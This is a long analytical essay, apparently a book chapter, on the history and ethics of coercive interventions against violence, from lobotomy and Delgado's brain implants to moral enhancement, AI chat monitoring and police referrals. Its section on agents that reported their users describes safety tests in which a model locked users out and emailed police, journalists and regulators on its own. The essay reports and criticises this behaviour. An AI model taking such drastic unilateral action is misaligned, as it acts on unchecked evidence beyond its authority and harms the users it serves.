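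The model's most serious omission is that the doctors' evidence was often wrong in the same direction. The model assumes that each doctor's evidence is right more often than not and that their errors are independent. But regression to the mean makes a useless treatment look good to almost everyone who tries it on patients at their worst. If each doctor has a 70% chance of seeing an apparent improvement after a useless treatment, 25 doctors who share their evidence will reach the wrong conclusion more than 98% of the time. Better communication would have made these doctors more confident in their mistake. They needed evidence from an untreated comparison group.

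### How the practices ended

Better evidence did not clearly end any of the seven practices by itself. The best comparison studies of lobotomy came after its decline had begun, and Stanley Walzer stopped testing newborns for extra chromosomes the year before the Danish results appeared. The trial of antipsychotics in people with intellectual disabilities probably influenced later guidance, but prescribing has fallen only slowly. A doctor with a desperate patient and no alternative may keep using a treatment even after reading that it does not work.

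A substitute solves that problem, which is probably why chlorpromazine replaced lobotomy so effectively. But a substitute can be used for the same purpose as the old treatment. Hospitals that had operated on patients to make wards quieter could now give them tablets instead, without anyone having to decide whether a quieter ward was a good enough reason to treat them.

The courts addressed how officials made decisions, but a state could often satisfy them by changing its procedure. Indiana replaced its unconstitutional sterilisation law with one that provided a hearing, then sterilised far more people. The Detroit ruling also depended on the evidence available at the time. The commission suggested in its report that the court's approach might not prevail in 1977, because newer studies made some operations look safer.

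The commission thought Oregon's law of 1973 was more likely to last. A surgeon there had to apply to a nine-member board appointed by the governor. The board first decided whether the patient's consent was informed and voluntary, and a patient who could not afford a lawyer could ask for one. The board then considered whether the operation was suitable and whether all conventional treatments had failed. Surgeons had to report the outcome of every operation the board approved. The board thus decided separately whether a patient agreed to an operation and whether anybody should be offering it, which hospitals had often treated as one question.

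Protest and the loss of funds ended projects faster than expert criticism did. The Los Angeles centre lost its main federal backer about a year after Governor Reagan announced it, and the Detroit project collapsed within days of the first newspaper story. By contrast, lobotomy flourished for nearly two decades after Adolf Meyer's warning, and Indiana repealed its sterilisation laws 61 years after David Heron attacked the American research behind them. The Los Angeles and Detroit projects ended before the centre had opened or anyone had operated, when no hospital yet depended on the practice and no doctor had past operations to defend. Stopping a project that early also means nobody finds out whether it would have worked. That loss seems small for the Detroit operation, which had one subject, and larger for research on violence that did not involve surgery.

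### Mistakes of fact, aim and authority

The failures make more sense if we separate three kinds of mistake. Doctors make a mistake of fact when a treatment does not do what they believe it does. They make a mistake of aim when it works as intended but they should not have wanted the result. A mistake of authority is a decision made by someone who had no right to make it, or one that nobody could challenge.

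The beliefs that a single gene caused feeblemindedness and that an extra Y chromosome made men violent were factual mistakes. The men who took sertraline in the Australian trial also mostly faced the risk of a factual mistake. They had volunteered, and everyone involved had good reason to want less violence. The open question was whether the drug worked, and a well-run trial is the right way to answer it.

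Alan Turing's treatment had the wrong aim, as did the drugs that Soviet doctors gave Leonid Plyushch, and no clinical trial could have exposed either mistake. Finding such a mistake requires someone to question what the treatment is for. Patients are often the first to do so, but doctors will not learn from their objections if they regard them as symptoms.

Eddie Millard's sterilisation involved a mistake of authority. Even if his tendency to steal had been hereditary, a prison doctor should not have had the power to settle the matter. Hearings, lawyers and appeals can prevent this kind of mistake, but they are much less effective against the other two kinds, as the hearings at Fort Wayne show.

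Most of the cases involved more than one kind of mistake, and one could hide another. Lobotomy is the clearest example. A hospital that aimed for quiet behaviour counted an apathetic patient as a success, so its figures seemed to show that the operation worked. A comparison group could have corrected the figures without anyone noticing that they measured the wrong thing. This is partly why calls for better evidence, though usually justified, were not always enough.

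### Ends, means and power

Historians' and participants' explanations of the disputes roughly match these mistakes. Valenstein wrote mainly about weak evidence and the incentives to ignore it. Peter Breggin and Science for the People saw psychosurgery as a way for the state and the medical profession to control people who caused trouble. Casey argues that the controversy of the 1970s was more than a power struggle. In his account, the critics doubted science and cared about ultimate ends, while the officials trusted standards and procedures and concentrated on means. These commitments were so different that no investigation could settle the dispute.

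Casey's reading explains why critics focused on surgery rather than drugs, which the evidence account does not. The philosopher Robert Neville pointed out at the time that psychiatric drugs affected far more people than psychosurgery did, and that surgeons understood their methods at least as well as other people who altered behaviour understood theirs. If critics had cared only about evidence and numbers, they should have spent most of their time on drugs. Surgery drew their attention partly because it permanently destroyed brain tissue, but also because it raised the question of whether anyone should remove violence from a person in this way.

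A Society for Neuroscience survey gives Casey some further support. About a third of the members replied, and 89% of those agreed that surgeons should never use psychosurgery to solve social problems, except when a patient had a recognised, incapacitating mental disorder. Many critics could have accepted the general rule, but most of the dispute falls within the exception. Mark and Ervin thought that repeated violence could itself be a sign of brain disease. If doctors recognise such violence as a disorder, the exception covers the patients the critics were worried about.

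Still, Casey probably separates the two sides too sharply. Gabe Kaimowitz, the lawyer who stopped the Detroit operation, told the commission that it had too little data to draw any valid conclusion. He also predicted that surgeons would relabel operations for behaviour as treatment for pain or epilepsy. These are arguments about evidence and procedure. In 1976 more than 200 people attended a conference on human experimentation that the commission had arranged to hear from minorities. They wanted to treat psychosurgery as experimental, have independent committees with minority members review it, forbid it for prisoners and detained patients, and refuse research money from law enforcement agencies, but they did not ask for a complete ban. Their proposals covered both means and ends, and the commission adopted some of them. Compromise was possible on many points, though not with people like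 Stokes, who thought racial mistrust had made effective regulation impossible.

The power account is strongest for patients in custody and weakest for those who sought treatment themselves. It does not fit the commission's 61 volunteers well, because most were middle-aged, all were white, and many were grateful to their surgeons.

### The trouble with choosing failures

A defender of medicine could object that this comparison is biased because it draws on notorious treatments. Such treatments will show overconfident doctors, weak theories and uncontrolled studies, but successful treatments may have had them too. To learn whether these flaws lead to failure, we need to look at treatments that someone picked without knowing how they turned out.

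The mental hospitals of the 1920s and 1930s provide a rough test, because desperate doctors there tried many drastic treatments at about the same time. Henry Cotton removed patients' teeth, tonsils and parts of their colons on the theory that infections caused insanity, and about 30% of the colon patients died. Other doctors put patients into comas with insulin. Neither treatment proved much use. But Julius Wagner-Jauregg gave malaria to patients with syphilis of the brain so that the fever would treat the syphilis. This sounds at least as reckless as lobotomy and it killed many patients, but it worked, and he won a Nobel Prize for it in 1927.

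Electroshock is an even closer comparison. It came from the same decade and wards as lobotomy, and doctors later rejected the original theory behind it. Some hospitals used it as a punishment. It can also do harm. In one of the commission's studies, patients who had received more than 50 shock treatments had severe memory problems, although their long illnesses may have contributed. But it helps some people with severe depression when other treatments have failed, and doctors still use it at lower doses. Valenstein added that a ban on treatments nobody understood would have included aspirin for most of its history.

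The seven cases also include successes. Antipsychotics probably prevent some violent crime by people with psychosis, and castration probably reduces sexual reoffending in some men. A sceptic in 1952 who rejected lobotomy because its theory was unproven and it had no comparison group would have been right, but the same rule would have led them to reject chlorpromazine by mistake.

The objection therefore rules out using these cases to estimate how often confident doctors are wrong, or to conclude that a weak theory or an ambitious inventor means a treatment will fail. It does much less to weaken the argument about evidence. Uncontrolled reports made lobotomy and chlorpromazine look equally promising, so doctors needed comparison groups for both to tell them apart. The objection also does not excuse the mistakes of authority, because Millard would still have deserved a hearing before Sharp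 operated on him even if vasectomy had prevented crime.

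## Machines that detect and correct aggression

In all seven cases, people decided whom to treat and when. By 1970 José Delgado, a Spanish-born physiologist at Yale, had built a system in which a computer decided when to stimulate the brain. It used his "stimoceiver", an implant that sent out brain recordings by radio and stimulated the brain when it received a signal. Normally a researcher watched the recordings and pressed a button to send that signal. In an experiment on a chimpanzee called Paddy, a computer program analyzed the recordings and triggered the stimulation itself, which made the system an early closed-loop device.

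### Paddy

Paddy's amygdala produced spindles, which are short bursts of electrical activity. Whenever the system detected one, it caused her a painful or unpleasant sensation by stimulating the central grey, a region deeper in the brain. *The Forgotten Era of Brain Chips* (Horgan, 2005) reports that she produced 50% fewer spindles after two hours and 99% fewer within six days. Delgado wrote that she also became "quieter, less attentive and less motivated during behavioral testing".

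The program suppressed almost all the spindles, but it measured nothing else, and fewer spindles do not necessarily mean less aggression. Earlier researchers had treated similar bursts in cats as a sign of general arousal. If that was true of Paddy, the system was punishing her for being alert, which would explain why she paid less attention. She may also have become subdued simply because the repeated stimulation was unpleasant. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving another animal the same number of stimulations at random times.

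Nobody had programmed the system to protect Paddy's attention or her willingness to work, so it would have kept going however listless she became. People noticed the change only because they were testing her behaviour separately. The lobotomy hospitals made a similar mistake when they counted apathetic patients as successes, although their staff, unlike the system, could see the patients.

Delgado suggested that this "automatic learning" might suppress epileptic seizures or panic attacks. In *Physical Control of the Mind*, Delgado (1969) had also described a gentler method, in which a computer recognises the activity before a seizure and stimulates an area that blocks it. Blocking a seizure does not require the patient to suffer, and patients can usually say whether they want fewer seizures. In *Jose Delgado*, Lorusso, Mohan and Jacobs (2022) regard the Paddy experiment as a forerunner of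 modern closed-loop stimulation, though they note that the method was not yet systematic.

### The bull and the psychocivilized society

Delgado was already famous for stopping a charging bull by radio on a Spanish ranch in 1963 or 1964. Newspapers reported that he had made an aggressive animal gentle. *The Missing Manuscript of Dr. Jose Delgado's Radio Controlled Bulls* (Marzullo, 2017) translates his own fullest account from Spanish, and that account suggests a less impressive result.

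Delgado had put electrodes in the caudate nucleus, which helps control movement, and in the thalamus. With a current of 0.5 milliamps in the left caudate, a bull named Cayetano turned its head to the left. At 0.7 milliamps it walked in a full circle, and at 0.9 it circled faster. Lucero, the bull in the famous photographs, stopped abruptly at 1 milliamp but charged again "furiously" as soon as the current ended. Stimulation also made bulls stop walking or chewing, so it seems to have interrupted whatever the animal was doing. Marzullo compares this to stopping a man's arm as he throws a punch, which would not make him any less angry.

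Peter Snyder, whose father took over Delgado's laboratory, goes further in the Stimulating Brains podcast interview *Peter Snyder about Jose Delgado*. He thinks Delgado knew he was controlling the bull's movement and deliberately let people believe he was controlling its mood. Some evidence supports Delgado, who reported that after repeated stimulation the bulls tolerated people in the ring for several minutes without charging. But they may have been tired or confused, and he did not report measurements such as heart rate that might have shown whether they were calmer.

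In another experiment, Delgado gave a cage of macaques a lever that stimulated the dominant male's caudate nucleus. A female learned to pull it whenever he threatened her. It made little difference to her whether he was calm or only unable to attack. This difference would matter a great deal to a human patient, who might be just as angry as before but unable to act or explain why.

Delgado wanted to use this knowledge to build a "psychocivilized society", whose members would influence their own mental functions. He hoped for "a less cruel, happier, and better man". He considered unwanted remote control of one person's brain by another "quite improbable", and thought the expected benefits outweighed the danger. He also doubted that a machine could pick up a thought from one brain and reproduce it in another. But the system that subdued Paddy needed only a recognisable signal and a place where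 stimulation was unpleasant, not the ability to read her thoughts.

His work with patients gave him reason to be careful. He implanted electrodes in about 25 people, mostly with schizophrenia or epilepsy, and found that the effects of stimulation varied even within the same patient. In one experiment with two Harvard researchers, stimulation made a young woman with epilepsy smash the guitar she had been calmly playing, narrowly missing a researcher's head. She was evidently Julia S., from Mark and Ervin's book. A device meant to prevent rage could therefore cause it by stimulating the wrong place.

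Horgan reports that a violent young woman and her parents begged Delgado to operate on her, but he refused because she had no clear neurological disorder. Snyder, however, says that Delgado was very interested in implanting electrodes in Connecticut prisoners, which made Yale uncomfortable. Snyder was a child at the time, so his account of Delgado's intentions is probably second-hand.

### A computer for parolees

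Other researchers wanted to monitor people after they left prison. In Boston in the late 1960s, the psychologist Ralph Schwitzgebel tested a tracking system on 16 volunteers, several of them borderline juvenile delinquents. Each wore a battery pack and a transmitter under his shirt, and rooftop relay stations sent his location to a central screen, according to Chavkin's *The Mind Stealers* (1978). Schwitzgebel hoped such systems could replace prisons, which might one day become museums. But he warned in *Issues in the Use of an Electronic Rehabilitation System with Chronic Recidivists* that misuse could have extremely serious consequences for civil liberties.

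In 1972 the criminologists Barton Ingraham and Gerald Smith proposed combining this kind of tracking with Delgado's implants. Sensors would send a parolee's location and physical state to a computer. In their example, the computer locates a parolee with a record of burglary in a shop that has closed for the night. He is breathing fast, his muscles are tense and his adrenaline is rising. The computer calculates the probabilities and either alerts the police or sends a signal to his brain that makes him forget or abandon the burglary.

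Delgado could make a patient clench a fist or feel afraid, but no signal existed that could remove one particular plan and leave everything else alone. It would also have been hard to recognise a crime from the sensor readings. A man may breathe fast because he is running for a bus or arguing with his wife, and someone carrying out a planned assault may be fairly calm.

Even a very accurate system would make many mistakes, because it would make so many decisions. Suppose it checked a parolee once a minute and wrongly detected danger in only one check out of 10,000. It would make 1,440 checks a day, so it would stimulate his brain without cause about once a week. With 1,000 parolees, it would produce about 144 false alarms a day. A parole officer who received an alert could ask the man what he was doing, but an automatic stimulator would act before anyone could ask.

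Schwitzgebel defended surveillance as better than confinement in some of the worst prisons in the world. That is a serious argument for monitoring a man who would otherwise stay locked up. It does not apply to people who would have been free anyway, and a cheap system makes it tempting to monitor them too. A monitored man's friends and family also lose privacy, since what they do with him or tell him may end up in an official record.

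American officials eventually adopted the tracking without the implants. Corrections officials began using electronic monitoring in Florida in 1984, mostly to check whether people were home during a curfew. Mainprize (1996), in *Elective Affinities in the Engineering of Social Control*, reports that the number of units in daily use nationwide grew from 95 in 1986 to 17,548 in 1994. He attributes the growth to crowded prisons, cheaper computers and a political demand for toughness.

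Schwitzgebel wanted a therapist and an offender to communicate through the device, and believed that monitoring alone would not help anyone. He never showed that his version worked as therapy, and the agencies that later used the technology mostly wanted it for control. Hopkins Burke's textbook chapter *Conclusions* describes an American research programme on implants that could cause pain, paralysis or death in an offender about to commit a crime. There is no good evidence that anyone is close to using such an implant.

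### The case for moral enhancement

Since 2008, philosophers have debated a more general version of Delgado's hope called moral enhancement, which means using drugs, surgery, stimulation or genetics to improve people's motives or conduct. Thomas Douglas, who also defended offering chemical castration to prisoners, made one of the more modest cases for it. He argued that people are sometimes morally permitted to use biomedical means to weaken their own "counter-moral emotions", which interfere with sympathy and moral reasoning.

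The main example in Douglas (2011), *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, is a judge who grew up in a racist home and knows he still tends to treat Black defendants more harshly. A drug could reduce this bias. Douglas suggested that violent impulses might also count as counter-moral emotions in some people and some circumstances. This qualification matters because anger can also move someone to defend a victim or resist an unjust government.

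The philosopher John Harris, who generally supports human enhancement, objected that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, so education and better reasoning are the obvious remedies. Douglas replied that a treatment can work without correcting the cause. Painkillers relieve pain without healing the injury, and repeated exposure can reduce people's fear of spiders without teaching them which spiders are venomous. These examples show that direct treatment is possible, but not that any existing drug does it well. The large Australian trial of sertraline in impulsive, violent men found no overall reduction in violent offending.

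Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu were much more ambitious, and wanted urgent research into biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, since moral education has improved people slowly. They pointed out that it is easier to do great harm than great good, and that technology is giving small groups the power to kill huge numbers of people. They argued that because human morality developed in small communities, people care most about those near them and the near future, and respond weakly to large numbers of distant victims. In 2008 they suggested that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory.

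To remove most of the danger, the treatment Persson and Savulescu propose would have to work extremely well on almost everyone, including people determined to avoid it. Suppose a million people could each build a weapon of mass destruction, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using one in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year would be about 63%. Halving everyone's chance would lower this only to about 39%, and an attack within five years would still be about 92% likely. Persson and Savulescu could reply that they never proposed treatment as the only safeguard, and that even a partial reduction in the risk of catastrophe is worth a lot. That is fair, but it makes compulsion harder to justify, because controlling the weapons might achieve more while interfering less with people.

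They also admitted a circular problem. The people who would develop and distribute moral enhancement are the same imperfect people who supposedly need it.

### The God Machine and the freedom to fall

In 2012 Persson and Savulescu imagined the God Machine, a computer that can read and change everyone's thoughts. It leaves people alone almost all the time, even when they lie or cheat in minor ways. But when someone intends to commit murder or a similarly grave wrong, and would otherwise inevitably do it, the machine changes the intention. The person believes he changed his mind on his own.

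Harris's main objection to this kind of moral enhancement is that it destroys freedom. He often quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that doing right is no longer an achievement if nobody can choose to do wrong.

Persson and Savulescu answered that someone who never intends to commit a grave wrong would choose as before, so the machine would not make his good conduct less his own. A person could also ask to be connected, much as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. Persson and Savulescu accepted that connecting people against their will would take away some freedom, but thought that preventing murder and rape could be worth the loss. Societies already try to make murder impossible in some situations, for example by locking doors, and few people think this deprives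 a would-be murderer of something valuable.

A man stopped by a locked door, however, can tell that somebody has stopped him. He can protest, and other people can hear his reasons. If a machine changes his intention without his knowledge, he cannot object, because he no longer wants what he wanted a moment earlier. This matters most when the designers are mistaken about which acts are grave wrongs. A machine that followed British criminal law in 1952 might have treated Alan Turing's relationship with another man as something to prevent. It would have recorded only that it had prevented a crime, and Turing would not have known that it had intervened.

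The thought experiment avoids the practical problems by assuming that the machine always recognises a settled intention and never misjudges a wrong. It is a good way to ask whether freedom to commit murder is valuable in itself, and many people will reasonably answer that this freedom is worth less than the victim's life. It is much less useful for deciding whether to build a device that makes mistakes.

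Douglas answered a broader version of the freedom objection. He wrote that a sex offender with strong deviant desires may be free to behave well, but should try to weaken those desires unless he is rightly confident that he will never act on them again. Few people object when someone avoids a bar where he is likely to be unfaithful, though he too is changing his emotions without reasoning himself out of them. Both men choose for themselves, so these examples support voluntary treatment much better than compulsory treatment.

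### Too much of a good motive

Nicholas Agar, another philosopher, worried that strengthening only one moral capacity beyond the normal range could make a person's moral judgment worse overall, because good judgment depends on several capacities working together, including empathy and reasoning. Someone with extreme empathy might favour the crying child in front of him over a hundred children he cannot see. Agar was more comfortable with treating people whose moral capacities are unusually weak, because the treatment would then aim for a balance that already exists in other people.

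Persson and Savulescu replied that this could be their aim too. Some people are naturally more altruistic and fair than others without being unbalanced, so enhancement could make others more like them. That answers the objection in principle, but it requires a treatment that can adjust several motives at once. Paddy's system reduced a single signal and also changed her attention and motivation.

Robert Sparrow objected to the power that moral enhancement would give some people over others. A teacher who gives a pupil reasons has to treat him as someone who can answer back and may show the teacher to be wrong, a risk that someone who alters another person's motives with a drug does not face. Sparrow also feared that if enhancement made some people morally better, they would have an argument for holding more political power than everyone else.

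Persson and Savulescu answered that people already differ in how moral they are, and that this does not give the more moral people a right to rule. Enhancement could even reduce the inequality if the least moral people received it first. This is a good answer to Sparrow's second point but a weaker answer to the first, because somebody would still have to decide who the least moral people were, a judgment that eugenic officials and Soviet psychiatrists were confident they could make.

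### Closed-loop devices today

Doctors now treat epilepsy with closed-loop implants. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the RNS System, which detects abnormal activity in the part of the brain where a patient's seizures start and sends short pulses to interrupt it. In the main trial, surgeons implanted the device in 191 people, and the stimulation was left off in about half of them for a blinded period. Seizures fell by 38% with stimulation and by 17% without it. In 2025 the agency also approved an adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease.

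Mood is harder to treat this way because doctors know of no brain signal that indicates the same mood in every patient. In 2021, researchers in San Francisco reported on a woman with severe depression. They recorded from her brain for days and found a pattern in her amygdala that tended to appear when her symptoms were bad. Her implant then detected that pattern and stimulated a different area, where stimulation had made her feel better in testing. Her depression improved quickly.

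Like the system in the Paddy experiment, this one responded to activity in the amygdala by stimulating another part of the brain. But the stimulation relieved the woman's distress, while Paddy's was a punishment, and she could tell the researchers if it was making her worse. A study of one patient who knew about the treatment cannot show how well it works in general. Other small studies have tried closed-loop stimulation for binge eating and post-traumatic stress, with two patients in each.

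As of December 2026, there seems to be no published trial of a closed-loop device for human aggression. The hypothalamic implants that surgeons use for severe aggression deliver steady stimulation rather than responding to warning signs.

Machine learning could make such a trial easier to design, because engineers would not have to write a rule for recognising a dangerous pattern. They could give a program many hours of brain recordings with the moments before attacks marked, and it would learn which combinations of signals tended to come first. The program could also adapt to each patient.

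But someone still has to label the attacks in the recordings. If carers do it, the program may learn to predict whatever they find difficult, including shouting or refusing a bath. Attacks are also rare. A patient who attacks someone twice a week provides about 100 examples a year, among more than half a million minutes of recording. The program could easily learn to recognise pain or fear instead, since these often come before an attack. Stimulating the brain at those moments might hide the patient's pain without treating it. A fair trial would need to measure the patient's pain, alertness and interest in things he enjoys, as well as the number of attacks.

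The philosopher Frederic Gilbert has argued that devices which predict brain activity pose a particular problem for autonomy. His starting point was an Australian trial, published in 2013, in which 15 people with epilepsy received implants that warned them when a seizure was likely. A warning can give a patient more control, because he can take medicine or get out of a swimming pool. But he may rely on the device so heavily that he stops trusting his own judgment. If the device acts automatically, he has no part in the decision.

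Gilbert and his colleagues later interviewed some of the participants, whose experiences varied widely. One woman felt that the implant had become part of her and was distressed when she had to give it up after the company ran out of money. Another participant disliked the constant reminders of being ill.

Gilbert's distinction suggests a less intrusive device for managing aggression, which would warn a man that he was likely to lose his temper and let him decide whether to leave the room. He could ignore false alarms, but also correct warnings. The device would suit someone who wants help with his temper, but it would do little for most of the patients who now receive brain stimulation for aggression, because their intellectual disabilities are often too severe for them to understand the warning.

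## AI systems with power over harmful behaviour

No computer yet monitors a violent person's brain and decides when to intervene, but software already scans what people write for signs of violence. The software's owners therefore have corrective power, the authority to block, report, penalise or alter a person's behaviour rather than only advise.

### Chatbots and the police

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, monitors its users' conversations. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags some conversations, and trained staff read each flagged exchange in context. They can dismiss it, close the account or send it for a deeper investigation using set criteria. If the investigators find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI tells the police. The investigators can find such a risk even if the user has not mentioned all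 three of a victim, a weapon and a date.

Software therefore selects what the staff see, and people decide what happens next. Users can appeal if they lose an account, but OpenAI describes no appeal against a police referral, and a user may first learn of the referral when officers arrive.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company did not disclose how many led to arrests, which countries they went to or how many conversations its staff had reviewed. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of user accounts in the first half of the year, and 28 emergency requests. One request may cover several people, but the company now seems to volunteer information about violence more often than governments ask to read conversations.

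OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. In May, federal agents gave the local police two months of his messages. The police visited the woman, who had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him. He pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation, according to a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting, 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). He had also told the chatbot that he had bought several guns. His lawyer said he owned none, according to 박's Korean report, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026).

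Brazilian authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. Rijo reports that the lawyer complained that OpenAI had handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police also saw only one side of the conversation. The replies could matter a great deal, for example by showing that the chatbot had encouraged a fantasy or had been helping with a story.

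OpenAI has faced more criticism for not reporting a user to the police. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, injured about 25 and then took her own life in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, according to Canadian police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had detected and banned her account the previous June but had not told the police. According to Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the province sued OpenAI in September for failing to notify the authorities. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the lawsuit also alleges the company never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, despite public apologies from its chief executive, Sam Altman.

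Nobody can know whether a police visit in June would have prevented a shooting in February. A threat eight months before an attack is also hard to call imminent, so OpenAI's current rule might not have covered it. But the ban alone did nothing to protect the town, and it may have kept OpenAI from noticing if the user became more dangerous.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also reports some users. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two referrals in six weeks, one over an alleged threat to Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic has not published a threshold for either referral.

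### Scoring the risk of violence

Since 2007, Spain has used a program called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. When a woman reports a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the program turns the answers into a risk level that guides how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level, but the Eticas Foundation, which audited the system in 2022, found that they accepted the program's rating about 95% of the time, so in practice the program sets most risk levels. A woman who thinks her level is too low can ask a judge for a protection order, which the man can contest in court, but she cannot see how the program weighed her answers.

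In 2024 Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré reported in the *New York Times* on Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her seven weeks after VioGén had rated her risk as low. A review of 98 such killings found that 55 of the women had a low or negligible rating, as did about 83% of women in active cases. On these figures, men killed women with higher ratings nearly four times as often as women with lower ones, even though the police were supposed to be giving the women with higher ratings more protection. The score therefore helps to identify the women in greater danger, but a low rating is still a poor reason to send a frightened woman home.

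Britain's Ministry of Justice began a more speculative study in 2023. Officials first called it the Homicide Prediction Project and later "Sharing data to improve risk assessment". They wanted to know whether police and official records on 100,000 to 500,000 people could help identify who might kill. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, uncovered the project through freedom of information requests, and *The Guardian* reported it in April 2025. The documents Statewatch obtained listed mental health, addiction and self-harm among the data that officials expected to be useful.

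Statewatch believed that the data included people without convictions, which the ministry denied. The ministry also said the work was only research, so no official was meant to act on a score. Homicide is so rare that almost no one such a program flagged would go on to kill. The people in the data did not know about the project, so they could not object to it.

### Agents that reported their users

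An AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email, could report someone without a person deciding to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report from May 2025, describes tests in which the model had access to a computer's command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and instructions such as "take initiative". It often locked the users out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police. In one test it wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration about what looked like faked clinical trial results.

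The scenarios were artificial and gave the model unusually free access and unusually bold instructions. Even so, the model decided alone, from files it could not check, and the accused could answer only after it had sent the email. Anthropic thought such reports might be right in principle but warned that they could misfire if the files were incomplete or misleading. Someone could also plant false files to make an agent report a rival.

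### What developers now tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, largely rules this behaviour out. It tells Claude to raise concerns, suggest alternatives or decline to continue, and to avoid drastic action on its own, because Claude often sees only part of a situation, cannot take time to gather evidence or consult colleagues, may be deliberately deceived, and can repeat one mistake across many conversations. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct without permission could be right once other options have run out. But it does not yet trust Claude's judgment enough to allow this, and it notes that society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

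The constitution leaves Claude much freer to refuse than to intervene. People who seized power illegitimately have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse such help, as some of them did. This distinction makes sense in the medical cases too. An orderly in the Indiana operating room would have needed much less certainty to refuse to help hold Eddie Millard down than to attack the surgeon.

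OpenAI has taken a similar position. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly describes how its models should behave, said they should not act as enforcers of laws or morality, for example by whistleblowing. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should not pursue humanity's benefit autonomously. It says that if OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

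In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. One of the values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is minimising harm, which includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

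These two values can conflict. Under the new text quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what he might eventually decide as a decision he has already made. Models must also support human oversight, correction and shutdown. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, welcomes the section on oversight but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

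Both companies' rules govern what a model does by itself, but place no limit on what staff do with a conversation after software has flagged it.

### Who judges success

The medical cases suggest six cautions for systems like these. Four of them (on who judges success, weak evidence, consent and internal approval) are new inferences that AI researchers have not established. Other writers have argued for versions of the remaining two, on mistaken categories and on using one model everywhere, though mostly without drawing on medicine.

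Lobotomy looked effective partly because hospitals counted a quiet patient as a success, and a company that monitors conversations could make a similar mistake. OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end a chat when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person. ChatGPT will then have fewer long conversations about violence, whether those users calm down, move to another chatbot or stop telling anyone. OpenAI also says that its referrals are disrupting violent plots. According to Rijo, OpenAI supported this claim with links to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer who denies guilt.

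The company has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027. It has not committed to publishing the number of bans or ended chats, and it will decide which findings are meaningful.

A defender of OpenAI could answer that outsiders check its work, whereas nobody checked a mental hospital's. Police investigate the referrals, prosecutors have to prove their charges, and the Florida man's former girlfriend had her own evidence against him. This is much better than a surgeon rating his own patients. But courts see only the users whom the company reported. To learn whether reviewers choose well, an independent team would have to follow up all the referrals and a random sample of flagged users whom the company did not report.

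### Acting on weak evidence

The Detroit doctors nearly made a permanent change to Louis Smith's brain on very little evidence. Few of an AI system's actions are as permanent. A user can ignore a refusal and a company can restore an account, but a police referral is harder to undo. The Brazilian farmer cannot get his 54 days back if he is innocent. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT privacy questioned as OpenAI confirms police access in extreme cases* describes fears that false reports could bring armed police to innocent people's homes.

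It would be too simple to forbid irreversible action on weak evidence, because a killing is irreversible too. Suppose a user will attack someone with probability p, and a referral would prevent the attack half the time. Suppose also that preventing an attack does B times as much good as a referral does harm to a harmless user. Referring him then does more good than harm if:

0.5 × p × B > 1 − p

If B is 1,000, a probability of 0.2% is enough, even though the police would visit up to 500 harmless people for each real attacker. If the police detain people for weeks, so that B is only 100, the probability has to exceed about 2%.

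Weak evidence that would not justify a harsh response can therefore justify a mild one. That favours a conversation with a police officer or mental health worker before any arrest, unless there is other evidence of danger. A company also cannot set a sensible threshold for reporting without knowing what the police will do with its report, because the same message might lead to a polite visit in one country and two months in jail in another.

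### Consent and control

The Detroit judges doubted that a detained man could freely agree to surgery when pleasing the staff might get him released. Most ChatGPT users, by contrast, can stop using it, but many did not know what they had agreed to. In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed in the middle of a long blog post that it might refer users to the police, and Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that the response was furious.

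The medical comparison fits better when someone else controls the person's choices. An employee may have to work with an AI agent that can read the whole company's email. A prison could offer earlier release to men who let software monitor their messages. A prisoner might agree so that he could go home, as the woman at Fort Wayne did when she accepted sterilisation.

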